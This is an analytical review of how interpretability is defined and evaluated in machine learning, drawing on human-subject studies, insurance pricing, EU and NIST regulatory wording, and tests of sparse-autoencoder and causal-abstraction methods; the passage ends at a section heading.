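Barbiero and colleagues complained in January 2026 that existing definitions of interpretability do not help anyone test or design a model. For example, a bank that orders an "understandable" model from two suppliers cannot tell which supplier has delivered one.

As a remedy, they offer their four symmetries, which relate a model to its user's concepts and ways of reasoning. Each symmetry suggests ways to satisfy it and rules out some models. To make a model share its user's concepts, for instance, a developer can build a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts that people have named, such as "steady income", and then bases its decision on those alone. But if an unrestricted neural network makes the final decision, the model still fails the requirement to combine concepts in a way the user can follow.

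They apply the same test to whole areas of research. People who work on concept-based models have focused on shared concepts and paid little attention to how the models combine them. Those who reverse-engineer neural networks have paid less attention to whether the parts they find match human concepts. Whether or not the four symmetries are the right ones, the test gives researchers more to act on than the word "understandable" does.

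Barbiero and colleagues answer three opposing views. One, which they attribute to Kevin Murphy, is that interpretability will never have a universal mathematical definition. Many researchers point out that interpretability depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply, correctly, that a definition can mention the user and still be universal. For example, a shoe fits if it matches the wearer's foot, and this definition holds for everyone even though the same shoe fits only some people. But somebody has to measure the foot to know whether the shoe fits. The equivalent of the foot in their theory is the structure of the user's mental models, which is "assumed to be given".

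Another objection is that the four symmetries may not be enough, because researchers disagree about what "simple" means and may discover other properties that matter. Barbiero and colleagues answer that they can add or refine symmetries as needed. This is sensible, but a bare stipulation could not turn out to be incomplete, so they are doing more than stipulating. They also expect the objection that many researchers will find the mathematics unfamiliar, and reply that each symmetry has an intuitive example.

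None of these replies addresses the possibility that a testable definition might test for the wrong thing. Testable criteria are easy to find. For example, anyone can check whether a loan's application number is even.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to find out whether a criterion tests the right thing. They distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of a model, while researchers measure how good the diagnoses are. Explanations written by people provide a baseline, because researchers can compare how much they help with the same task.
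- In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, often without any special training. They might predict a model's output from an explanation, say what would have to change to produce a different output, or choose the better of two explanations.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a formal property of the model, such as its number of variables, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

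For the loan formula, 2j − 3m + s, an application-grounded test might send refused applicants their own records, some with a wrong entry, and count how many applicants find the mistake. A human-grounded test might give volunteers the formula and an imaginary applicant with three years in the job, two missed payments and two months' savings, who scores 2 and needs 4. The volunteers would then say what change would reverse the refusal. Another year in the job would be a correct answer, but another month's savings would not. The functionally grounded test is to count the formula's variables.

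Counting variables takes almost no effort, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate after someone has validated the proxy, for example in experiments with volunteers. A researcher who presents a new method as better because its models are sparser assumes that those experiments have been done. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow exceptions when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The exception for immature methods is easy to abuse, because a method can stay immature for years.

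With this condition, a definition becomes a hypothesis that experiments could count against, unlike a bare stipulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's approach would have the lender make a claim such as "Refused applicants find more wrong entries when the formula has at most seven variables than when it has more." If experiments support this claim, developers can count variables from then on instead of testing every new model on people. If applicants do just as well with twenty variables, the lender has no reason to stop at seven. If they do badly even with three, it needs another criterion.

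Experiments on one task may reveal little about another. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under thirty. A computer could look for a few underlying factors that account for the results. It could then use them to predict which methods would suit a new task, much as a film website predicts what a viewer will like.

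Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that these factors might include how much time users have, how experienced they are, and whether they need to understand the whole model or a single decision. An applicant who can spend an evening reading a letter may be able to follow seven variables, but a clerk with a customer waiting may not. Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that the table would be expensive to fill, since each cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

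### A checklist for insurance pricing

Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, develop a definition that an inspector can apply without such experiments. They build on Rudin and colleagues' approach, in which each field sets its own constraints. Experts in the field draw up a list of requirements, and a model counts as interpretable only if it meets them all. Laub and colleagues expect this to reduce disputes between people with different ideas of what is understandable.

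For insurance, they chose six requirements by looking at the older pricing models that actuaries already consider interpretable and at research on interpretable machine learning:

- The model gives an exact description of how each variable affects the output.
- It shows which variables interact and how the interactions affect the output.
- It ranks the variables by importance.
- It is sparse, meaning that it includes only variables with a significant effect.
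- It is monotone where experts expect it to be, so that a worse claims record does not lower the predicted number of claims.
- It is smooth, so that predictions do not jump about as a variable such as the driver's age increases.

Laub and colleagues regard monotonicity and smoothness mainly as practical requirements, which help actuaries justify a model's results to other people.

Their own model has a separate small network for each variable and for each selected pair of variables, and adds up the results. In simplified form,

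log(expected claims) = constant + Σ s<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + Σ h<sub>jk</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>, x<sub>k</sub>) + log(time insured)

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the effect of one variable and h<sub>jk</sub> the additional effect of a pair. Because the formula gives a logarithm, raising any term by 0.1 increases the expected number of claims by about 10.5%, whatever the other terms are. People read a curve for each variable and a heat map for each pair. The network for a pair can have ten hidden layers, but Laub and colleagues do not require anyone to understand its parameters. The model has no terms for three variables at once because these would be hard to draw.

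Laub and colleagues tested the model on records of 163,212 Belgian motor insurance policies. They dropped four variables that made almost no difference, including the driver's sex, and kept seven variables and five pairs. People can read the resulting model from twelve charts. It predicted claims slightly better than all six alternatives on every measure used. Its mean absolute error was 0.2157 claims, compared with 0.2172 for an ordinary neural network.

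An auditor gains a lot from this. Belgium's former bonus-malus scale ran from 0 to 22, with higher levels for worse claims records. None of the five pairs includes this variable, so a single curve shows its whole effect. The auditor can check all 23 levels and confirm that the expected number of claims never falls as the record gets worse. The auditor can also see that the driver's sex is not an input. With an ordinary neural network, testing a sample of drivers would not rule out an exception among the others.

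Some of the requirements are less definite than they look. Laub and colleagues leave the number of variables and pairs to the developer. They encourage smoothness with a penalty during training, but set no threshold for it. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether a model is sparse or smooth enough to count as interpretable.

The policyholder gains less. Suppose an insurer bases its prices on this model, and a driver who is moving from Liège to Ghent wants to know how the move will affect the premium. The model represents the driver's home by latitude and longitude, which appear in five of the twelve charts: a curve for each, a heat map for the two together, and heat maps combining longitude with the car's age and with its power. The driver would have to read all five and add up the changes to get the change in expected claims, but the premium also depends on how much claims cost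 and what the insurer adds for itself. If the price goes up, the charts help explain why, but they don't show that it is fair to charge people more because of where they live.

Laub and colleagues define an interpretable pricing model as one whose requirements make cause and effect "transparent and easily understood by humans". They conclude that a model is interpretable once it meets their six requirements, because they chose the requirements to ensure this understanding. The claim that the requirements ensure it is another hypothesis about people, and a model can meet all six without any policyholder seeing the charts. Actuaries, who read such charts for a living, might well confirm the hypothesis for themselves, but that would not show that drivers can understand the charts.

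### Official definitions and duties

The official documents on interpretability mostly refer to people, though in different ways. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8367), defines interpretation as a human's ability to derive meaning from something, such as a model's output, in order to make a decision. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, an explanation might mention irregular fuel flow, while the driver's interpretation is that the car needs a mechanic.

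Broniatowski applies the distinction to an algorithm that recommends rejecting a rental applicant. The explanation gives the weights in the formula and shows that the result falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and needs to establish one. By this standard, the loan formula and its weights are an explanation, so limiting the number of variables would at best make a model easier to explain. Broniatowski also compares interpretability with qualities such as flexibility and resilience, which engineers have found hard to measure in a standard way because they depend on context and social judgement, but still expects better definitions to eventually lead to metrics for checking compliance.

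Version 1.0 of NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* draws a similar distinction. In it, interpretability concerns what an output means given the system's purpose, and explainability concerns the mechanism. NIST is revising the framework, so this wording may change.

The European Union's AI Act is binding. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a lender that buys a scoring model. The duty concerns the system's design, but whether the design is good enough depends on what the deployer can do with the system. Article 13 also requires instructions for use covering, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks and the measures for human oversight. An inspector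 can check most of these against a list. The refused loan applicant is not a deployer, so must rely on other rules, such as the one the European court applied to the Austrian phone customer.

The Commission's text of Article 13, current as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendments, but the duty does not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that came into force that day postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* says they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex to the Act and from 2 August 2028 for the systems covered by another. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the first group as standalone systems and the second as systems embedded in products.

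The reasons for the delay support the modest defence. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden partly to the late preparation of technical standards. Danish Standards explains that companies were supposed to have standards before the duties began, because standards help them turn legal requirements into concrete processes. This applies to all the duties for high-risk systems, of which Article 13 is only one. Still, a company that has to make a system "sufficiently transparent" would find it easier to comply if a standard specified what to check.

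In their technical specification TS 6254, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) observe that people use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" inconsistently. They choose "explainability" as an umbrella term to help organisations comply with regulations that use any of these words, and define it as a property of a system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for its behaviour. Explainability in this sense belongs to the system, as solubility belongs to sugar, but no one can say whether a system is explainable without specifying the audience.

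A March 2025 draft by ISO/IEC (2025) also defined "intrinsic interpretability" as the property of a model whose structure or content holds its decision process "in an intelligible way". According to a note in the draft, millions of parameters do not usually count as intelligible. The draft defined simulatability as an ability of humans, whereas Lipton treats it as a property of models.

| Document | What the wording refers to | Whose understanding matters | Status |
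|---|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8367 | What a person can do with an output | The user who has to make a decision | Research report |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | What an output means, given the system's purpose | Left open by the definition | Voluntary, under revision |
| Article 13 of the EU AI Act | The system's design and what it enables people to do | The deployer | Binding, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
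| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | A property of the system that enables people to comprehend it | A given audience, which someone has to specify | Published technical specification |

None of this wording limits the number of variables in a model or sets any other threshold for its form. A regulator who wanted such a threshold would have to show that it helps the people in the third column.

### Compliance without understanding, and duties nobody can check

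Suppose a regulator limits lenders to seven variables. A lender that uses the long formula could group its 300 weighted variables into seven subtotals with names like "payment behaviour" and "household stability", call the grouping data preparation, and present its model as a sum of seven terms. The model would make the same decisions as before, but it would now comply. Earlier experiments might have shown that people can follow formulas with seven variables, but those formulas would have had variables like "years in the job".

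A proxy can therefore stop being reliable once somebody enforces it. The regulator could insist that every variable be a fact the applicant can check, but the lender could then look for the next gap in the rule. To know whether the limit still works, the regulator would have to keep testing it with people, on the models that lenders build in response. Lists of required information have a similar weakness. A developer might include everything Article 13 requires in the instructions, and a bank clerk might read it all and still not know what to tell a customer who scored 3.

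A duty to make people understand has the opposite problem. To decide whether a system is transparent enough for a lender to interpret its output, an inspector needs to know which of the lender's staff have to interpret it, what they should be able to do, and how often they may get it wrong. If nobody settles these questions, even a careful developer can't tell whether its system complies, and an inspector may be unable to prove a violation. Loan applicants might then be better off with a crude limit on the number of variables.

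The inspector could settle the questions with an experiment. Fifty bank clerks might each receive ten refused applications and say, for each one, what change would have led to approval. The regulator would still have to choose a pass mark, perhaps requiring 45 of the clerks to get at least eight answers right. The pass mark is also a stipulation, but it sets how much failure the regulator will accept in something that clerks actually do. Testing every system this way would be expensive, so a regulator might reasonably check the form of most models and test people's understanding of only a few.

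British drink-driving law combines both approaches. When Parliament introduced the alcohol limit, it kept the older offence, so prosecutors can still charge a driver who is below the limit but unfit through drink. A regulator could likewise limit the number of variables and still act against a lender whose staff cannot interpret the scores. Keeping the two questions separate also lets lawmakers improve the limit, as Scotland did in 2014 when it lowered its limit to 50 milligrams.

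## Whether models that meet the criteria are better understood

A lender that limits its formulas to seven variables needs to know whether applicants understand them better than longer ones. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups of researchers tested such claims by giving people models and asking them questions with known answers. Short models helped with some tasks but not others. Work on neural networks has since found that some interpretability measures give high scores to networks that have learned nothing.

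### Two variables or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and almost always the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied. Some people had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used all eight facts. In each group, about half the people saw the model's weights and the rest saw only its prediction.

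The two-variable model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It meets a seven-variable limit whether or not anybody sees those numbers, and the eight-variable model exceeds the limit by one.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-variable model guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results.

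A short formula made the model easier to predict, but only for people who could see it. When the formula was hidden, this benefit disappeared, even though the model still had only two variables.

Predicting the model did not make people use it better. The model was usually more accurate than the participants, who would have done better on typical apartments by copying its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the visible two-variable model more closely than the hidden eight-variable one, and found no significant difference. In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, they measured how far participants moved towards the model's prediction after seeing it:

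weight of advice = |u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>| / |m − u<sub>1</sub>|

Here u<sub>1</sub> is the person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u<sub>2</sub> the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of 0.25. Again the two groups did not differ significantly.

The results on correcting the model's mistakes were worse. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, far too much for a one-bedroom home. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where everybody had written down an estimate before encountering the model.

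Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people, using only the two-variable model. Without a warning, those who saw the weights corrected the model less, as before. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, visible weights no longer made a significant difference.

This result is compatible with the pneumonia case, where a visible rule about asthma would have exposed the fault. A doctor who questions that rule is examining the model, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another with the weights on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had picked the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because they could tell from the weights that the model would overvalue it. Seeing the weights helped the researchers find the model's fault but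 made it harder for the participants to correct for it. Even if an auditor finds a lender's formula easy to check, the lender therefore cannot assume that clerks using it will catch bad decisions.

### Working through a model by hand

Simulatability, the requirement that a person can work through a model in reasonable time, is easy to test directly. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The variables were called a, b, c and so on, like those in the renamed loan formula, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge.

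Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. For the regression and the network, they filled in a form that took them through every multiplication and addition. Slack and colleagues then changed the input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could look at their earlier calculations but had no form to fill in. Guessing would get half the answers right on either task.

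| Model | First answer right | Answer after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These figures are consistent with the common view that trees and linear models are easier to understand than networks, but the differences are smaller than one might expect. On the first task, the gap between the regression and the network could easily be due to chance. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, a success rate of 64% means that only about 27% of people knew it. The same calculation gives 54% for the tree.

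People did worse with the network than with the other models on the second task, which was to say what a small change would do to the output. They did no better than chance, although some of them had just worked through the network's whole calculation. A refused loan applicant who asks "What if I had missed only one payment?" is asking this kind of question. So a model can be simulatable even if the person simulating it can't answer the applicant's question without starting the calculation again.

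Slack and colleagues also tested their own criterion, the number of operations needed to run the model on a given input. In one of their decision trees, an input that stops after five questions takes 17 operations and one that stops after ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell with the count only for decision trees, although the paper's abstract describes the fall as general.

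Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which had more than 100 operations, and some people spent over half an hour on a network. But nobody saw a tree or a regression of that size, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the number of operations or the type of model caused the failures. The number of operations was a good proxy for the time people needed, but the evidence supports it as a proxy for accuracy in only one of the three types of model.

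### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

A model can be complex in several ways, and a developer who wants to simplify it has to choose which kind of complexity to reduce first. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared three kinds in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, using decision sets, which are lists of separate if-then rules. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, again so that participants could not rely on background knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check a proposed one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a recommendation.

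Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. Among people who answered correctly, the extra time depended on what made the rules complex:

- Each further rule added about one second.
- Each further item in a rule's conclusion added between 1.6 and 2.4 seconds.
- Each new concept added about six seconds.
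- Repeating the same condition in more rules had no significant effect.

The negative effect of new concepts was statistically significant for both meals and medicines. The p-values for the number of rules and items are significant only for medicines, although the paper's text attributes the significant results to meals.

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the reader has to learn. For instance, the lender might define "settled" as "at least two years in the job and no missed payments" and then use the word in several rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer report on the same experiments, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had expected such names to save time, but people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination every time.

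That is awkward for definitions under which a model is interpretable if its decision passes through a few concepts. Five concepts are easier to compare than 300 variables, but if the user has to learn all five first, using them may take more effort than using the rules they replace. Concepts that people already know may avoid this problem. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier study by Ute Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. So a limit on the number of concepts is probably not much use without a test of whether users already know them.

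None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told people to be accurate first and fast second. People who can take as long as they like may just need more time with a longer model, but a bank clerk with a queue at the counter might make more errors. People did make more mistakes when asked what a change would do than when asked about the recommendation itself.

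The large number of people excluded for failing the practice questions limits these findings. Some of them were probably rushing to get paid, so the exclusions don't show that most people cannot use a short list of rules. But the measurements come only from people who already could, so they may not apply to a lender's customers, who don't have to pass a practice test.

The best proxy may also vary from one task to the next. Lage's *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* describes a method that trains a model while periodically asking people how well they can use the candidates. The results suggested that different proxies suit different data sets. Slack and colleagues report that, for trees, the choice was between measures such as the total number of questions and the average path length. A developer who had already defined interpretability by one of these measures would have had no reason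 to look for the other.

### Simple models compared with black boxes

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues gave people more realistic tasks. In one study, 168 people who worked in education used models that predicted whether a school student would fail. In the other, 168 people who worked in real estate used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one model that researchers usually call interpretable (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees).

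All participants got a list of the model's most important variables overall. Those given a tree also saw its diagram, and those given a regression saw its formula. Some of those given a black box also saw explanations from SHAP, a feature attribution method, while the others saw only the list. Participants then predicted the model's output for one student or house, named its most important variable, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

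Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes on the two tasks. In both studies, people were best at predicting the output of a black box. They were worst at naming the most important variable when given a tree, because many picked the variable at the top of the diagram even though the list showed a different one.

This does not prove that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Each participant answered one question per task about each model, which left 160 answers for each kind of model in each study. With so few answers, a real difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected. Bell and colleagues admit that the question about the most important variable was confusing, because it showed people one student's record but asked about the model as a whole. They also report the ratings inconsistently, first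 saying that people found the interpretable models significantly more confusing and later that none of the four measures differed.

The result also seems less surprising given the information the participants had. A teacher who knows that past failures matter most to a model can often guess its output without seeing how it works. Slack and colleagues' participants had only letters and numbers, so they had to calculate the output, and the tree clearly helped them. A diagram may be most useful when people can't rely on what they already know.

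Bell and colleagues compare the black box to a television, which people can operate without knowing how it produces a picture. The comparison works for predicting a model's output, but less well for the refused loan applicant, who wants to find out whether the lender made a mistake. Neither task in these studies tested whether people could find that out.

### Descriptions of a network's components

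Nobody can read a large language model the way an applicant reads the loan formula, so researchers look for parts of it they can describe. Each layer of the model represents a word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild that list from a much larger set of patterns, using only a few at a time. Each pattern is called a latent, and researchers hope each will correspond to something a person can name.

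An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, too many to name by hand. In automated interpretability, another language model reads passages in which a latent was active and writes a description of it, such as "words about late payment". Then a language model that has only the description tries to predict where the latent is active in other passages. The better it predicts, the higher the description scores.

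Researchers score the predictions in several ways. In simulation, the language model estimates how active the latent is at each word, and researchers calculate how well the estimates correlate with the real activity. This takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use tests that take less. In detection, the language model picks out the passages in which the latent is active. In fuzzing, it gets passages with certain words marked and judges whether the right words are marked. Researchers usually report the chance that the language model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

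The criterion doesn't involve a person, but it looks like a reasonable proxy for human understanding. If a short English description lets a reader predict what a component does, a human reader should be able to use it too.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the scores depend on the network having learned anything. For each size of Pythia language model they used, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained autoencoders on the finished model and on versions with random weights, including the model before training. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder, mainly by fuzzing. As a control, they also fed the trained model random numbers in place of words, using new numbers each time a word appeared.

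In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower. The gap therefore narrowed in the larger models, which people most need help understanding.

A network with random weights can't predict text, but it still starts from the same numbers each time a given word appears. A latent in such a network may therefore be active only when the word "rent" appears, in which case "the word *rent*" is a correct description and earns a high score. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it was generally smaller and didn't grow.

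Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough evidence that researchers have found something the network learned. Suppose the latents of a trained model score 0.80 on average and those of a random copy score 0.78. Training accounts for only 0.02 of the first score. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely make this comparison. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, and they cite work by Adam Karvonen and others on models of chess games, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

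### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some researchers want to know which procedure the network follows, as well as what its components respond to. They can use causal abstraction to test a proposed procedure. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named steps, picks the part of the network's internal state that is supposed to hold the result of one step, and replaces it with the same part from a run on a different input. If the network is following the algorithm, its output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements for which this happens.

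The difficulty is in deciding which part of the state holds which step. Suppose a lender's network approves applicants who have both a steady job and a clean payment record. It has four internal states, P, Q, R and S, and approves only in state S. One possible algorithm checks the job, checks the record, and approves if both are good. Another checks whether the job and the record match, meaning that both are good or both are bad, and approves if they match and the job is steady. The two always give the same decisions. A researcher could label the network's states to suit either:

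| State | Applicant | Labels for the first algorithm | Labels for the second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | No steady job, missed payment | Job bad, record bad | Match, job bad |
| Q | Steady job, missed payment | Job good, record bad | No match, job good |
| R | No steady job, clean record | Job bad, record good | No match, job bad |
| S | Steady job, clean record | Job good, record good | Match, job good |

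To test the first algorithm, the researcher takes an applicant in state Q and replaces the record with the one from state R. The labels are then "job good, record good", which is state S, so the network approves, as the algorithm predicts. To test the second, the researcher takes the same applicant and replaces "no match" with "match" from state P. The labels are then "match, job good", which is again state S, so the network approves, as predicted. Every other replacement also gives the predicted result. Both algorithms score 100%, so the researcher can't tell from the test which of them the network follows.

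Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this happens very generally. They call the rule that translates a network's activations into labelled parts an alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction allows any such map that also works in reverse, so that the researcher can replace one part and translate the result back into activations. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

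- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

If these assumptions hold, *any* algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly under some alignment map. The assumptions ensure that each input produces different activations, so an unrestricted map can work like the table above, looking up the input and attaching whatever labels the algorithm requires. They also ensure that every output has activations that produce it, so the map can translate each new combination of labels back into activations that give the right answer.

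A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. So they also tried to train maps and tested them on new examples. One task used sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", where the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm finds the order of the names, then picks the one that should come next. The networks were Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two larger ones ever learned the task.

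With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained networks of every size. It also matched the smaller models, which never learn the task, though less well at the end of their training. None of these networks could do the task, so they cannot have been following the algorithm. The map itself probably produced the match, since it is a neural network that learned from examples with the right answers.

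On a simpler task with groups of numbers, the attempt failed for one of three algorithms, which stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think the maps were too small.

Linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the list of activations, gave a more believable result. The match came close to perfect only in the fully trained network, and it improved roughly as the network got better at the task. But requiring maps to be linear makes sense only if networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. The dilemma in their title is that researchers may miss what the network is doing if they use linear maps, but can find anything they look for if the maps are unrestricted.

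*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that the restriction may be less of a problem than this implies, at least for now. It mentions small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a step of its computation non-linearly. If that continues to hold, linear maps are a sensible choice for language models. The justification would depend on evidence about networks, so a new discovery could remove it.

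Researchers are still working out what a match between a network and an algorithm means. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if the two respond identically to every corresponding intervention, this does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To show that, a researcher has to divide the network into separate blocks and assign each variable to one. The lender's approvals and refusals alone would not reveal whether any part of its network represents the payment record.

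### When a criterion helps, fails, or is met by a random network

People who saw the two-variable formula were better at predicting the model, which is the kind of evidence needed to justify using a criterion as a proxy for understanding. A lender that wants applicants to work out their own scores therefore has some reason to keep its formula short and publish it. However, the evidence covers only this task and comes mostly from people without special training.

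The same result also supports using the number of variables to define interpretability, if the definition is offered as an explication in Carnap's sense. It is a first step towards the general laws about people that would make the definition fruitful. But the experiments support a law about short formulas that people can *see*, so the definition would have to include that condition too. The result doesn't support a bare stipulation, because no experiment could count for or against one.

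In the overpriced apartment example, the criterion fails on a different task. This is a small problem if the criterion is only a proxy. The lender can keep counting variables when it wants predictable scores, and use something else, such as a warning about unusual applications, when it wants clerks to catch bad decisions. A definition is less flexible because the same word covers both cases. A manager who hears that the new model is interpretable will probably expect clerks to notice when it goes wrong.

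A defender of the definition could reply that the participants understood the model but failed to notice the number of bedrooms. A short warning was enough to remove the disadvantage, which suggests that participants lacked attention more than understanding. Someone can know exactly how a formula works and still miss a case that it gets wrong. So the result doesn't refute the definition, but it does mean that nobody should infer from "This model is interpretable" that its users will catch its mistakes.

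The random networks raise a different and more serious problem. Heap and colleagues' finding is consistent with the descriptions being accurate, since a latent that responds only to the word "rent" is easy to understand even in a network that has learned nothing. If "interpretable" means "made of parts that have accurate descriptions", a random network might count as interpretable. But a high score alone is not evidence that researchers have understood what the network learned. To use the score as a proxy for that understanding, they also need to compare it with a random network's score and measure how abstract the latents are.

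Sutter and colleagues' result is a true counterexample to the definition that a network follows an algorithm whenever some alignment map makes the two match. Under this definition, an untrained network counts as following a procedure for completing sentences with the right name, although it can't complete them. If the definition is meant to capture the ordinary idea of following a procedure, the result shows that it is wrong, just as the existence of sisters shows that "sibling" doesn't mean "brother". Someone who had only stipulated the definition could accept the result, but would have to admit that "follows the algorithm" no longer implies that the network can do the task. A definition used as a proxy is easier to repair, since researchers can restrict the maps and check that random networks don't meet the definition.

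Criteria based on a model's form have the same weakness. Suppose the lender replaced the weights 2, −3 and 1 in its formula with three whole numbers drawn at random. The new formula would still have three variables, and applicants could probably predict its scores just as well, because the arithmetic would be no harder. Their success would show that they could follow the formula, but not that they understood anything about who repays a loan, since the formula would contain no information about that.

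## Defining interpretability through understanding, or replacing it with its goals

Someone who accepts that a technical criterion doesn't answer people's question can define interpretability so that a model counts as interpretable only if people can understand it. Or they can stop asking whether models are interpretable and work directly on what people wanted from interpretability, such as fair or justified decisions. Most philosophers who write about the problem prefer the definition, but Krishnan and some engineers would rather pursue the goals.

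### What philosophers mean by understanding

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel thought of understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation. Beisbart and Räz report that many philosophers have since given up this view. They also warn against relying on the feeling of understanding, because hindsight and overconfidence strongly influence it. A refused loan applicant may feel that "you did not meet our criteria" explains the refusal and still not know what to change.

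Recent accounts tie understanding to abilities instead. To understand something, a person has to grasp an explanation or other representation of it, and philosophers spell out the metaphor of "grasping" by saying what the person can do. Räz uses two such proposals. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say people grasp a representation if they can reason about it, manipulate it and work out what would happen if something were different. De Regt and Dieks say people grasp it if they can anticipate roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation.

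Suppose one customer has memorised that the loan formula, 2j − 3m + s, gives a score of 5 for three years in the job, one missed payment and two months' savings. Another can work out that a second missed payment would lower the score to 2, and can see without arithmetic that a long time in the job makes up for a missed payment. Both know something true about the formula, but only the second grasps it.

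Understanding also comes in degrees. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the example of a climate scientist who understands better than other people why wildfires have become more frequent. Someone who hears a short explanation about temperature and drought still gains some understanding.

People can understand why something happened, such as why the lender refused a loan, or understand a whole thing, such as the lender's formula. An applicant could fully understand the refusal without knowing how the formula treats people with thirty years in the same job. Fleisher starts from understanding why. Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability may be closer to understanding a whole thing, since this includes being able to answer several kinds of question about it.

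### How people grasp different kinds of model

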